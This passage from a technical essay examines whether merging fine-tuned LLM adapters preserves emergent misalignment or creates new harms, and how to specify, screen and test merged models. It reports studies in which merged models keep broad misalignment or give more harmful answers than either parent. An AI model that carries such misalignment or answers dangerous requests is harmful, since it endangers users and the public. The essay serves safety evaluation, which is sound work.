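| Merging rule | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55 | 70 | 44 | 69 |
| DARE | 56 | 76 | 43 | 69 |
| Magnitude pruning | 40 | 70 | 37 | 61 |
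| TIES | 26 | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| DARE with TIES | 39 | 59 | 33 | 49 |

TIES reduced both behaviours the most, but it still left half of the narrow harm in Qwen and over a third in Llama. In the five-adapter merges by Kozodoi and colleagues, TIES kept far more than averaging did. But averaging left each of those adapters at a fifth of its strength, while the weighted sum in this table leaves the misaligned adapter at 80%. Whether a rule preserves a behaviour better than averaging may therefore depend on the merge.

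Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to depend on many small weight changes, which pruning would discard. In another experiment, Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest 25% of the changes in a Qwen adapter, and 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm remained. Neither remained when they kept a random 25%. In Llama, the largest 25% preserved 57% of the broad misalignment and 80% of the narrow harm, while a random 25% preserved almost nothing.

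They conclude that changing an update's direction destroys a behaviour, while discarding its smaller entries does little damage. The claim about direction is less secure. Deleting half of the entries at random also halves the update's average strength, and it left 1% of Qwen's broad misalignment, the same as an equal merge with a benign adapter. Deleting a quarter left 48%, compared with 51% for a merge at λ = 0.25. DARE, which compensates for its random deletions, preserved about as much as the weighted sum. Much of the loss could therefore come from weakening the update rather than changing its direction.

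### An ability that no merge reached

Zhou and Rodolà's remaining experiment concerns a useful ability, answering questions about another model's activations. A language model fine-tuned to do this is called an activation oracle. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, software rescales an activation vector from the other model to the length of the oracle's own activation and adds it to that activation. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

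One test of Karvonen and colleagues' oracle uses models fine-tuned to play a version of the game Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle has to name the word from the models' activations, a task it was not trained on. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracles for Qwen3-8B, one trained only to classify activations and the other only to answer questions about a model's instructions. Neither oracle alone named the secret word more than 9.5% of the time, and the merges named it between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time. A third oracle, trained jointly on both tasks, named it 23.7% of the time, more than the two single-task rates added together. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's trained classification ability but only 53% of its ability to find secret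 words.

Zhou and Rodolà explain this geometrically. Every weighted sum of two updates, αΔW₁ + βΔW₂, lies on a plane called the span of those updates. The point on this plane closest to the joint oracle's update accounted for 37% of that update's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B-IT, so the remaining 63–70% lies outside the span. Choosing separate values of α and β for each part of the network raised the figures only to 40% and 33%.

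The closest point on the plane scored 9.7% on secret words. Gradually adding back the missing component raised the score almost linearly to 23.7%, but the component scored zero when applied to the base model by itself. This is good evidence that the joint oracle relies on something its two parents' updates don't supply.

### Can merging create new harm?

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create a superadditive emergent capability, meaning one that is weak in both parents and strong only after joint training. Their evidence is much too narrow to show that this holds for harmful abilities, since it covers only one ability and low-rank adapters from two model families. That ability is also difficult to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can seem to read hidden information when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text.

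The span argument is also more about weights than behaviour. It shows that no weighted sum of the experts' updates can reproduce the joint oracle's exact update, but different model weights might produce the same ability. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* shows that the position of the joint update also depends on how the model was trained. After one step of plain gradient descent on the full data, adding the experts' updates gives exactly the same model as joint training, so the joint update lies inside the span. Longer training moves it out. It would help to know how far apart two joint oracles are when they differ only in their random starting point. If they were far apart but equally good at finding secret words, distance from the span would be a poor guide to whether a merged model could find those words.

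The argument also doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour inside the span. The unsafe average in the earlier toy example, with a refusal score of 1 − 6ab, is in the span because it is a weighted sum. Even in the oracle experiment, the best merge beat the better parent by about 3 points, which is some new ability but much less than joint training produced. Choosing the best of several merges probably exaggerates this gain.

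Other merges have created abilities that neither parent had. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, merged a mathematics adapter with a coding adapter and tested whether the result could write programs to solve hard arithmetic problems. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama-7B base model | 5.9 |
| Coding adapter | 8.0 |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2 |
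| Joint training on both datasets | 18.8 |
| Merge | 21.1 |

The interaction contrast is 21.1 − 14.2 − 8.0 + 5.9 = 4.8 percentage points. If both adapters still solved every problem the base model could solve, together they solved at most 16.3% of the problems, so the merge, at 21.1%, must have solved some that neither adapter could. The merge used a weighted sum of the two adapters' updates in each layer, with the weights learned in a short training step. Merging can therefore create a superadditive ability, and in this case it worked better than joint training.

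*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the models' updates were larger than those from ordinary fine-tuning. When asked to calculate a change in a company's investments, the finance model took the wrong number from a table, and the mathematics model's answer drifted to unrelated companies. The merged model found both numbers and subtracted correctly. On a similar question, however, the mathematics model answered correctly and the merged model did not.

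All these tasks require two skills at once, just as giving real help with a dangerous request requires both knowledge and willingness. None of the studies measured harm, but there is no obvious reason only useful skills would combine this way. The deliberately constructed models described earlier did become harmful when merged.

If a few merges show no harmful behaviour, that is weak evidence that no merge of the same models would, because the result can depend heavily on the settings. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), three parent models solved 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese. With standard settings, merging them scored 4.4% under TIES and 35.2% under DARE with TIES. An automatic search over 1,000 trials found settings for DARE with TIES that scored 52.0%. A developer who tunes a merge for usefulness runs the same kind of search,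 and could find a harmful combination that a few standard merges would miss.

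## Stating what the merged model must satisfy

A search for harmful merges can find only failures that someone has defined. When Choudhary and colleagues merged a harm grader with a refusal expert under TIES, the result kept refusing but could no longer grade prompts. A developer who had required only refusal might have accepted this model, but would have rejected it if they had also written down what the grader was for. Telephone engineers depended on written requirements too, because features interact only if their combination breaks a stated property. They could usually state the property in a sentence about dialled numbers and ringing phones, but it is much less clear what to write for a fine-tuned expert.

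### Why learned components lack specifications

In traditional software, a specification determines whether an output is correct for a given input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) argues that machine-learned components have no such specification. People use machine learning for a task such as captioning photographs because they can't write down what makes a caption good. They judge the model by how often its output is acceptable, and they expect some of it to be wrong.

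In a program that calculates taxes, by contrast, each return is either right or wrong, and an engineer can check the income calculation separately from the deduction calculation. Fixing a bug in one part never makes the whole program less correct, although it may expose a bug somewhere else.

Learned components can break this rule. Kästner and colleagues take their example from Nushi and colleagues, who in 2017 studied a captioning system made of three models. A detector lists the objects in a photograph, with a confidence score for each. A language model without access to the photograph writes 500 plausible sentences with those words, and a ranker picks the sentence that best fits the picture. For one photograph of a teddy bear, the detector wrongly reported a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of it. The researchers corrected the detector's output by removing the computer and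 giving full confidence to everything really there, including a pair of glasses. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although there was no person in the picture.

Kästner and colleagues suspect that the language model treated a person in glasses as more likely than a bear in glasses, but say the cause is hard to establish. Whatever the cause, improving one component made the system worse. Replacing one expert in a merge with a version that refuses more often therefore may not make the merge refuse more often.

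It can also be hard to say which component is at fault. The same system captioned another picture as a blender on top of a cake. The detector had detected a non-existent blender with low confidence, and the language model ranked the sentence only 108th out of 500, but the ranker chose it anyway. The researchers could inspect what each model passed to the next, whereas a merged model has no such intermediate outputs.

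Kästner and colleagues still recommend writing partial specifications, such as a model's goal and the assumptions behind its training data. They see machine learning as a harder case of an old problem. Most specifications in ordinary software, they point out, are informal text such as library documentation, and many cover only part of the behaviour or omit side effects. Some exist only in people's heads. Engineers combine the components anyway, settle disputes about what a component should do as they arise, and mostly get working systems.

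This seems right for safety, where partial requirements are often easy to state. For example, we can require that a model not explain how to make nerve gas without fully defining a good answer. It is less convincing for public adapters, because people usually settle disputes about what a component should do by asking the person who made it. An adapter's author may be anonymous, and may never have thought about what the adapter should do in a merge.

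### Four kinds of requirement

A developer can write requirements for a merged model in at least four ways:

| Kind of requirement | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's own property | The merge still refuses 99% of the refusal expert's test requests | Harms that no expert's author tested for |
| A global property | Any model the company releases refuses 99% of a standard set of requests | Dangers that arrived with a new expert |
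| A relation to the parents | The merge gives no harmful answer that neither parent would give | Harm inherited from a parent |
| A generic sign of trouble | The merge doesn't produce endless repetition | Harmful answers in fluent prose |

Apel, von Rhein and colleagues (2013), in *Feature-interaction detection based on feature-based specifications*, examined how many feature interactions engineers can detect using properties that each belong to a single feature. They collected ten small software systems with a total of 32 interactions that the systems' authors had already documented. These properties were enough to detect 24 of the interactions, or 75%.

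One of the systems was an email program with optional encryption and forwarding. Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message and Bob's program forwards it to Dan. If Bob's program doesn't have Dan's key, it forwards the message as plain text. The developer of the encryption feature could forbid this with a rule about forwarding, but would first have to know that forwarding existed. Apel and colleagues instead require that a message which arrives encrypted also leaves encrypted. This rule refers only to the basic email program, yet it catches the forwarding problem and would catch any other feature that sent the message on in plain text.

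A refusal adapter's developer can do the same by stating the requirement in terms of the model's replies, without mentioning other experts. This is easier than in most software because every expert in a merge acts through the same replies. But the 75% figure shouldn't be carried over to merged models. It is a share of known interactions in systems with at most nine features, so it is weak evidence of how many unknown interactions such properties would catch.

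The property specified for an expert also tends to cover only what the expert is for. Calder and colleagues mention this as the frame problem, in which an incomplete description of a feature leaves open what the feature must not change. For example, a mathematics adapter might be required to solve 70% of a set of problems, and a merged model could meet this requirement even if it no longer refused any harmful requests. The adapter's author could also require that replies to prompts outside mathematics match the base model's. This requirement is close to part of the definition of weight disentanglement, and anyone can test it on harmful requests.

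Global properties apply to the whole system, whatever its parts. Apel and colleagues describe a building where fire control turns on the sprinklers, flood control detects the water and shuts off the supply, and the building burns down. A global rule that fire control takes priority would prevent this, but only someone who knew about both features could write it. Apel and colleagues conclude that global specifications are necessarily incomplete when people can keep adding features unknown in advance.

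A refusal requirement avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't name any experts, so it can apply to every merge. But the prompts used to test it still reflect the dangers their writers had in mind. Ten chemistry questions in a standard set may be enough for a base model that knows little chemistry, but far too few once someone merges in a chemistry expert. A developer who adds an expert with a new ability should therefore review the prompts as well as rerun them.

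### Comparing the merge with its parents

A merge can be more harmful than either of its parents. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged a Mistral chat model with a mathematics model. On HarmBench, the parents gave harmful responses to 54.75% and 46.00% of requests, and merges under three existing rules did so for 55.75% to 63.75%. In another experiment, the harmful response rate was 28.25% for WizardLM-13B, 15.50% for a coding model, and 37.00% to 37.75% for three merges of the two.

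With a limit of 30%, both parents in the second experiment would pass and all three merges would fail, which meets the formal definition of a feature interaction. The example is weak because no sensible safety standard would allow 30%. Dilution of the chat model's safety training might also explain the merges' higher rates. The researchers' own merging rule, which keeps apart the weights that matter most to each parent, gave rates below both parents' in both experiments.

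These averages don't show which requests drew the harmful answers. To compare the merge with its parents directly, an evaluator would give all three the same prompts and look for prompts on which only the merge gave a harmful answer. This should catch the combination of one expert's knowledge with another's willingness, even if it affects only a few prompts. It would not flag a merge of two adapters that both give dangerous medical advice, so a developer also needs a global requirement.

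"Would give" also needs a careful definition, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose both parents and the merge each have a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to every prompt, and the evaluator collects one reply per prompt from each model. On 1,000 prompts, the merge gives about ten harmful answers. Both parents gave harmless replies to nearly all of those ten prompts, so the merge appears to have developed new harms even though it behaves exactly like its parents. The evaluator needs several replies to each prompt from each model before calling a harmful answer new.

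### Why pass rates don't combine like logical properties

Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts and, to keep things simple, every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer that the model would give every time. Expert A fails on prompts 1 to 10 and expert B on prompts 11 to 20. Both refuse 99% and pass a 99% requirement. Their merge could do any of the following:

| Prompts on which the merge fails | Refusal rate | Meets the 99% requirement? | Harmful answers that neither parent gives |
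|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 99% | Yes | 0 |
| 1 to 20 | 98% | No | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 99% | Yes | 10 |

The merge that fails on prompts 1 to 20 gives no new harmful answers, but it has all of its parents' failures, which is enough to break a requirement that both parents met. The merge that fails on prompts 21 to 30 gets the same score as its parents, but all ten of its failures are new. A refusal rate and a comparison with the parents therefore can't replace each other.

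If both experts refused every prompt, a merge with no new harmful answers would also refuse every prompt. Engineers can reason from logical properties because they carry over in this way. If each expert refuses 99% of prompts, the same reasoning guarantees only 98% for a merge of two experts and 90% for a merge of ten, since the experts may all fail on different prompts. To guarantee 99% for a merge of ten, each expert would have to refuse at least 99.9%. All these guarantees assume that the merge has no new harmful answers, which can't be inferred from the experts' scores.

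A threshold such as "at least 99%" is still a good requirement for the merged model, because the model either meets it or doesn't. But knowing that the parents met it is much less informative than it sounds.

### Generic signs of trouble

All of these requirements need someone to say what counts as harm. Telephone researchers also looked for behaviour that would be a fault in almost any system, such as deadlock, where parts of a system wait for each other forever, and non-determinism, where the same event in the same state can have more than one result. *Detection of feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification* distinguishes "specified-property" approaches, which check one formal description against another, from "general-property" approaches, which need only one description.

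Calder and colleagues thought that generic criteria were "possibly" more suited to finding unpredicted interactions, because they don't depend on properties written for particular features. They did not measure this. They also noted that most published results with formal methods were still at the proof-of-concept stage, where researchers confirm interactions they already expect.

Language models have no exact equivalent of deadlock, but some behaviours would suggest that a merge had gone wrong whatever its parents were for:

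- It repeats itself until it reaches the length limit.
- It gives the same reply to unrelated prompts.
- It contradicts itself when someone rewords a question, or refuses a request and then carries it out in the same reply.
- It refuses many more harmless requests than either parent does.

This list is an analogy and still needs testing on real merges. Deadlock has a precise definition and is nearly always a fault, whereas some variation between a chat model's replies is normal. It would make sense to measure each sign in the parents too and look for a large increase in the merged model.

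Some merges do show such signs. Ma, Liu and colleagues describe a merge of three Llama-3 experts that repeated phrases like "the answer is 42" regardless of the prompt. A merge of WizardLM and the coding model under a different rule stopped following instructions. The researchers left its safety scores out of their results because a model that answers nothing is only superficially safe. An evaluator could have spotted both failures with a few ordinary prompts.

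But the same checks would probably have missed one of the Mistral merges, which gave harmful responses to 62.00% of requests and still solved 59.21% of a set of school mathematics problems, more than its chat parent did. Generic signs therefore can't replace a test with harmful requests. They are most useful as a quick first check, and as a warning that a low harmful-response rate may not mean much.

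### Tests that travel with a component

If each expert's author knows best what the expert should do, the author could publish a test with it. Kästner and colleagues illustrate this with two plugins for WordPress, a program for running blogs. One replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiley face. Each works alone, but the weather code ends in ":]", so if the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the end of the code into a face and the weather report never appears.

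Specifying the plugins to prevent this is hard. If each one assumes that it receives the original blog post, nobody can use them together, but if each one allows for any change by other plugins, its author can promise almost nothing about the result. The author can instead supply a sample post and a test that must pass whatever else the user has installed. The weather plugin's test then fails as soon as the smiley plugin is active, even if neither author has heard of the other.

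For learned components, Kästner and colleagues suggest a test dataset on which accuracy must stay high. A self-driving car's traffic-light detector, for example, should always recognise obvious traffic lights, whatever other components do. A refusal adapter could likewise come with a set of harmful requests, and a mathematics adapter with both maths problems and harmful requests, to check that it hasn't weakened refusals. Anyone who merged the two would run both tests on the result. Each adapter's developer would write one test instead of one for every possible combination, although every merge would still need testing. If the prompts are published, developers may train later experts on them, and those experts could pass without being safer in general.

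An adapter's test needs more detail than a plugin's, because nobody should expect a refusal adapter to work at a tenth of its strength. The author therefore has to state the mixing weights for which the test should pass. Here is what a published record might contain, with invented entries, and whether Hugging Face's documentation describes a place for each item:

| Item | Example | Place on Hugging Face |
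|---|---|---|
| Base version | The base model's name and exact revision | Fields for both, but the revision can be empty |
| Mixing range | 0.5 to 1.0, by addition, with up to two other adapters | None |
| Prompt set | A named set of 1,000 harmful requests, with its revision | A field for the name, and an optional one for the revision |
| Threshold | At least 99% refused | None, only the score obtained |
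| Judge and generation settings | The judge's name, its instructions and the sampling settings | Optional free-text notes |

Such a record is a simple contract that contains a guarantee and the conditions under which it holds. An assume-guarantee proof would need both parts in a much stricter form. The record gives whoever merges the models a definite test to run, but it doesn't prove anything about an untested merge.

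### What hubs and model cards record today

The base model's name is the best-supported item. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, which documents a common file format for adapters, the configuration file has one field for the base model's name and another for its revision. The revision is empty in both of the page's examples, and the stated minimum includes neither field. Yet Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the software reads the name from this file to decide which base model to load. If the owner of the base model changes its weights without changing its name, an adapter with no recorded revision could end up on a model that its author never tested. (Aharon and colleagues' audit shows that mismatched base models are already common.)

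Merged models have a similar gap. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the metadata in a model card, the descriptive page that accompanies a model, can list a merge's parents by name. The documentation doesn't mention fields for the merging rule, the mixing weights or the parents' revisions. An uploader can put these in the card's text, but a program that checks merges automatically couldn't rely on finding them there.

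A newer format for test scores comes closer to what a travelling test would need. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, which describes the feature as a work in progress, requires the name of a registered benchmark, a task and a score. The dataset's revision, the date and notes on the set-up are optional, as is a token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own service. Anyone can propose a result for someone else's model, so an independent evaluator could supply a safety score the author left out. However, the format has no field for the score a model must reach or for the exact version of the model tested. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* asks for a "decision threshold" where a model uses one, but this seems to mean the cutoff for the model's predictions, not a pass mark for the model. The course also says that a model can be published without a model card.

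Popular models nearly always already have a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But many of the safety sections contained only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of what had been tested or under what conditions safety got worse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a more varied sample of 100 cards, where about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

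Even the better-documented fine-tuned models can have gaps in their records. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, started with about 2,700 models derived from four small base models and cut them to about 1,300 with a keyword filter. They then used a language model to check whether each model card documented the task, training method, dataset and safety. They chose models to test from those with the highest-scoring cards, and some of these had no safety notes. Even a card that mentions safety may not include a threshold or a set of prompts.

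Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record which earlier models influenced a model, how its developers aligned it, and how it behaved in realistic tests of misuse. They also suggest software that would keep this information with the model when someone fine-tunes or redistributes it, since safety documentation tends to get lost in later versions. A merged model's card would need the records of all its parents and a mixing range for each parent. Adding those fields to existing formats should be fairly easy. Getting model authors to fill them in will probably be harder, since they can already leave the base model's revision blank.

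Even with good records, a developer would have too many combinations to test. Liu and colleagues collected 958 public adapters for a single base model, which form 458,403 pairs before anyone varies the mixing weights.

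## Screening pairs of experts before merging

Telephone companies couldn't analyse every combination of services either, so researchers looked for a quick check to run first. This check, called filtering, discards combinations that are unlikely to interact, leaving engineers more time to analyse the rest. The European project P509 (1995–97), whose partners included Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom, made filtering the second of four stages. Engineers would update the descriptions of their services, filter the combinations, analyse the remaining ones in detail, and then solve the problems they found. The project did not develop its filters in detail. *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2002) proposed a filter that needs only a one-line description of each service.

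### A filter for telephone services

The method has three steps:

1. Describe each service by who triggers it and how it changes a connection. B triggers call forwarding, which turns (A, B) into (A, C). A triggers call screening, which turns (A, B) into (A, announcement).
2. Rewrite one of the two descriptions with the people in every possible role. One version of screening then turns (A, C) into (A, announcement).
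3. Compare each version with the other service's description, and flag the pair if it matches any of six rules.

One rule flags two services that the same person triggers on the same connection, such as call waiting and call forwarding on a busy line. Another flags loops, in which each service sends the call back to where the other started. The remaining four flag cases where one service sets up a connection that the other blocks, diverts or sends back to the caller. For example, forwarding produces the connection (A, C), which screening then blocks.

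The descriptions leave out timing and data, so the filter treats a screening service as if it blocked every call. This makes false alarms more likely, but nobody needs to see the list of blocked numbers. Each service also needs only one description, no matter how many others it might be combined with.

Kolberg and Magill tried the filter on 12 services, which form 66 pairs and 1,026 possible call configurations. It flagged 95 configurations, or 9.3%. They found no interactions among the ones it discarded, and some questionable behaviour in all 95 it flagged. Whether those 95 include false alarms depends on what users expect. For example, if B forwards a call to C and C's phone later rings the caller back, the caller may be puzzled if C is a stranger, or pleased if C is B's secretary.

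This is a very good result, but the services and their interactions were already well known. Kolberg and Magill also acknowledge that one could see three of the rules as aimed specifically at two of the services. The filter handles only pairs, and it can't describe three-way calls.

### Interactions visible in code

*On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions*, by Kolesnikov, Apel and colleagues, examines whether interactions visible in a program's code predict interactions in its performance. Two features interact in performance when together they make the program faster or slower than their separate effects would suggest. Analysing code takes fairly little computation, but to find the performance interactions in mbedTLS, an encryption library, the researchers had to run 1,921 versions of it 30 times each.

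The researchers assumed that features could affect each other's speed only if function calls connected their code. This cut the possible interacting pairs and triples from 134,057 to 452 in mbedTLS and from 524 to 131 in SQLite, a database engine. None of the 19 real performance interactions was lost.

However, the automatic analysis couldn't follow some indirect connections, so the researchers added 13 code interactions by hand. Thirteen of the 19 performance interactions matched only these additions, so the automatic filter alone would have discarded those 13. The researchers had read the code to confirm the performance interactions, which may have helped them notice the connections the analysis had missed.

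Predicting interactions was much harder than narrowing the search for them. When each of the 73 automatically detected code interactions in mbedTLS was used to predict an interaction among exactly the same features, only three predictions were right.

Both filters work because some pairs of features never occur together in a call or in the code. Merging always combines the experts' task vectors in one model, so a filter for merges can't rule out a pair on structural grounds and has to rely on statistical warning signs.

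### Checking the files first

Those warning signs are meaningless if the adapter files are faulty. Aharon and colleagues found in their audit that adapters with a mismatched base model or a near-zero update inflated the measured interference by about ten percentage points. When they repeated the work on Mistral-7B-Instruct, two of the four candidate adapters failed the audit.

Both faults would also distort a filter's results. The direction of a near-zero update may be mostly noise, and its length will look very different from any other expert's even though it can hardly change the merge. A mismatched base model is harder to spot from the numbers. If two fully fine-tuned experts come from a different version of the base model, subtracting the wrong version adds the same error to both task vectors and makes the experts look more alike than they are. The audit takes little compute and needs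 no prompts, so it makes sense to run it before any other screening.

### Five warning signs in weights and activations

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, calculated 28 measures for all 190 pairs of 20 image-classification experts. They merged each pair under five merging rules and recorded how much of the experts' accuracy the merged model kept. This table lists four of their measures, with the range of their correlations with retained accuracy across the five rules. It also includes the share of sign conflicts, which they didn't test.

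| Measure | Formula | What it requires | Correlation with accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | τ₁·τ₂ / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖) | One pass through the weights | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Norm ratio | Shorter length / longer length | One pass through the weights | −0.06 to 0.09 |
| Sign conflicts | Share of weights that the experts move in opposite directions | One pass through the weights | Not tested |
| Subspace overlap | ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖² / k | Decomposing every weight matrix | 0.00 to 0.07 |
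| Activation similarity | a₁·a₂ / (‖a₁‖ ‖a₂‖) | Running both experts on sample inputs | 0.03 to 0.52 |

Here ‖τ‖ is the length of a task vector. V₁ and V₂ contain the k input directions to which each expert's update responds most strongly in a given layer (k was 10), and a₁ and a₂ are the experts' average activations on the same inputs.

A developer might use the cosine similarity between two experts' weight updates to flag pairs whose updates point in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues merged a harm grader with a refusal expert, and the merge collapsed. That pair would have passed this check because their updates were nearly orthogonal. A high cosine doesn't show that a merge is safe either. If two experts weaken refusals by changing the weights in the same direction, adding their updates makes a larger change than either made alone.

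**Norm ratio.** The norm of the refusal expert's update was four to five times that of the grader's, so a filter that flagged ratios above three would have caught this pair. It might have missed the collapse in the rerun with matched training data, where the refusal expert's update was smaller.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) describe another collapse in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They merged a mathematics model and a coding model, both made from Qwen2.5-7B. The two updates differed in length by a factor of only about 1.2 and had a cosine of 0.26, so the pair would have passed both checks. Separately, the experts solved 84.4% and 81.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, but the merged model solved 22.0%, even though each expert's mixing weight was only about a quarter. The norm ratio can also raise false alarms. Three Llama-3.1-8B experts with very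 different update lengths merged without trouble, and the merged model averaged 62.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 60.2% for the base model.

**Sign conflicts.** The mathematics and coding experts moved 42% of the weights in opposite directions. Two unrelated updates would do so for about half the weights, so this doesn't look like a warning. Lee and colleagues tested two related measures of disagreement on 22 merges and found them worse than guessing. In comparisons between a merge that collapsed and one that didn't, the collapsed merge had the higher disagreement score only 8% of the time on one measure and 25% on the other. This is probably because the measures ignore the size of the updates, and many small updates can conflict often without doing much harm.

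If **subspace overlap** is low, the two experts' updates respond most strongly to different inputs in each layer. This measure can't detect interactions between one expert's changes in an early layer and the other's in a later layer. It also leaves out weaker directions, which may matter. For task-vector addition and TIES, overlap among the ten weakest directions predicted accuracy better than overlap among the ten strongest, with correlations of about 0.21 and 0.28.

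**Activation similarity** was the best of the five. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* reports similar results for 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B experts. The distance between their activations correlated significantly with lost accuracy under four of five merging rules, while cosine, sign conflicts and two other weight measures did not under any, though a weak correlation could easily go undetected with only 28 pairs. One reason to expect activation distance to predict lost accuracy is that if two experts' activations are a distance d apart, a merged model's activations must be at least d/2 away from one of them.

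The researchers also used the measure to choose better combinations. In one group of eight adapters merged with TIES, the worst-affected task lost 70.8% of its performance. Replacing that task's adapter with more compatible ones reduced the worst loss to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another.

But the two studies disagree about when activation similarity works. For the Qwen experts, it worked except with DARE. For the image classifiers, it worked reasonably well with DARE and hardly at all with TIES or task-vector addition. Both studies took their sample inputs from the experts' own tasks. A safety filter would have to compare activations on harmful requests, and even then it would find no difference between the experts at a unit that is inactive in both and turns on only in the merged model.

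### Predicting which merges will collapse

Combining measures works better than using one. Zhou and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of their 28 measures and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging rule and the size of the image model. The weighted sum therefore explains between a fifth and a half of the variation in accuracy, which is enough to help rank pairs but too little to approve a particular pair for merging.

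The most informative measures compared the experts' gradients, which show how each model's error changes with its weights or inputs. These measures also take the most resources to compute, because they require sample data and a backward pass through each model. The best combination of measures also depended on the merging rule, so a developer who switches from averaging to TIES needs to screen the pair again.

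Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper predictor for language models. It measures how much the experts' changes differ at each weight and averages the variance over the merged weights to get I. The score is

c√(I/K)

where K is the number of experts and c is an extra multiplier applied to their average. For a model with 7 billion parameters, computing I takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor. Seven of the 22 merges collapsed, meaning that they fell more than 10 percentage points below the base model or could no longer predict ordinary text. The score flagged five of the seven and none of the 15 harmless merges. Lee and colleagues also fixed the threshold and predicted the results of 14 merges before testing them, and 12 predictions were right.

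Both wrong predictions were false negatives. A mathematics and finance merge fell from the base model's average of 68.1% to 37.0%, and a merge of a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version fell to 39.3%. The two coding models had nearly the same update, so merging them was much like applying one expert at half strength. Their failure is therefore probably not an interaction, and a score based on disagreement can't detect it. The total size of the updates separated all 22 merges correctly, which fits the idea that a merge fails when it moves too far from the base model, but this comparison was made after the results were known.

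Screening would be much easier if some adapters merged well with any partner, because a developer could then score 958 adapters instead of 458,403 pairs. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will it Merge?* that how well an adapter merges depends mostly on the adapter itself. They merged each adapter repeatedly with random partners and measured how well it still performed its own task. Adapters retained their performance best when the base model already knew something about the task. The length of the update predicted mergeability poorly overall, although the least mergeable group in one collection had unusually long updates.

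Zhou and colleagues disagree, because success in their experiments depended on the partner and the merging rule. Both views could be partly right. An adapter may do well with most partners but fail with a particular one. An average over random partners would hide that failure, even though safety depends on the particular partner.

### Why mergeability is not safety

All these predictors concern performance on ordinary tasks. Lee and colleagues state that their screen doesn't measure safety and that merged models need separate safety tests. Anyone who tries a collapsed merge that prints runs of zeros will notice the failure. But if a chemistry expert and a very obliging chat expert both keep their abilities when merged, a good mergeability score would make that dangerous pair look more attractive.

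A closer equivalent of Kolberg and Magill's filter would describe each expert's behaviour instead of its weights. Evaluators could record how far each expert lowers the base model's refusal score, how much hazardous knowledge it has, and whether the merge depends on it for protection. Simple rules could then flag pairs whose combined reductions in refusal score exceed the base model's safety margin, pairs that combine hazardous knowledge with willingness to comply with harmful requests, and merges that would dilute a protective expert. For the Llama adapters, this would require 958 sets of tests, and evaluators would only need to merge flagged pairs. The filter would still miss interactions that don't show up when either expert is tested alone, and it needs testing on real merges.

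### The cost of a missed pair

A false negative can do much more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary test, but a pair that the filter wrongly drops gets no detailed analysis. Users will probably notice and complain if the merged model has lost mathematical ability, but if it has stopped refusing certain dangerous requests, the first person to notice may be someone who wants them answered.

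It is also hard to show that a filter's false negatives are rare. Lee and colleagues' score missed two of seven collapses, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 4% to 71%. Suppose a safety filter discarded 90% of the 458,403 Llama pairs, or about 412,600. If evaluators merged and tested 300 of these at random and found them all safe, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the discarded pairs were unsafe, which would still allow for up to about 4,100 unsafe pairs.

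A developer can reasonably use a filter to decide which pairs to test first or to shorten a list of candidates. But any merge they intend to release needs its own safety test, however well the pair scored on the filter.

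## Testing merged combinations

A developer can find out how any merge behaves by making and testing it, but there are too many possible merges to test them all. If each adapter has only one possible mixing weight, twenty adapters form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and, in total, 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. With four possible weights per adapter, such as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the pairs alone give 3,040 different models, and all the combinations give about 95 trillion.

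Programs with many optional features have the same problem. Engineers usually test a small sample of combinations, chosen so that every small group of features appears together in at least one of them.

### Covering arrays

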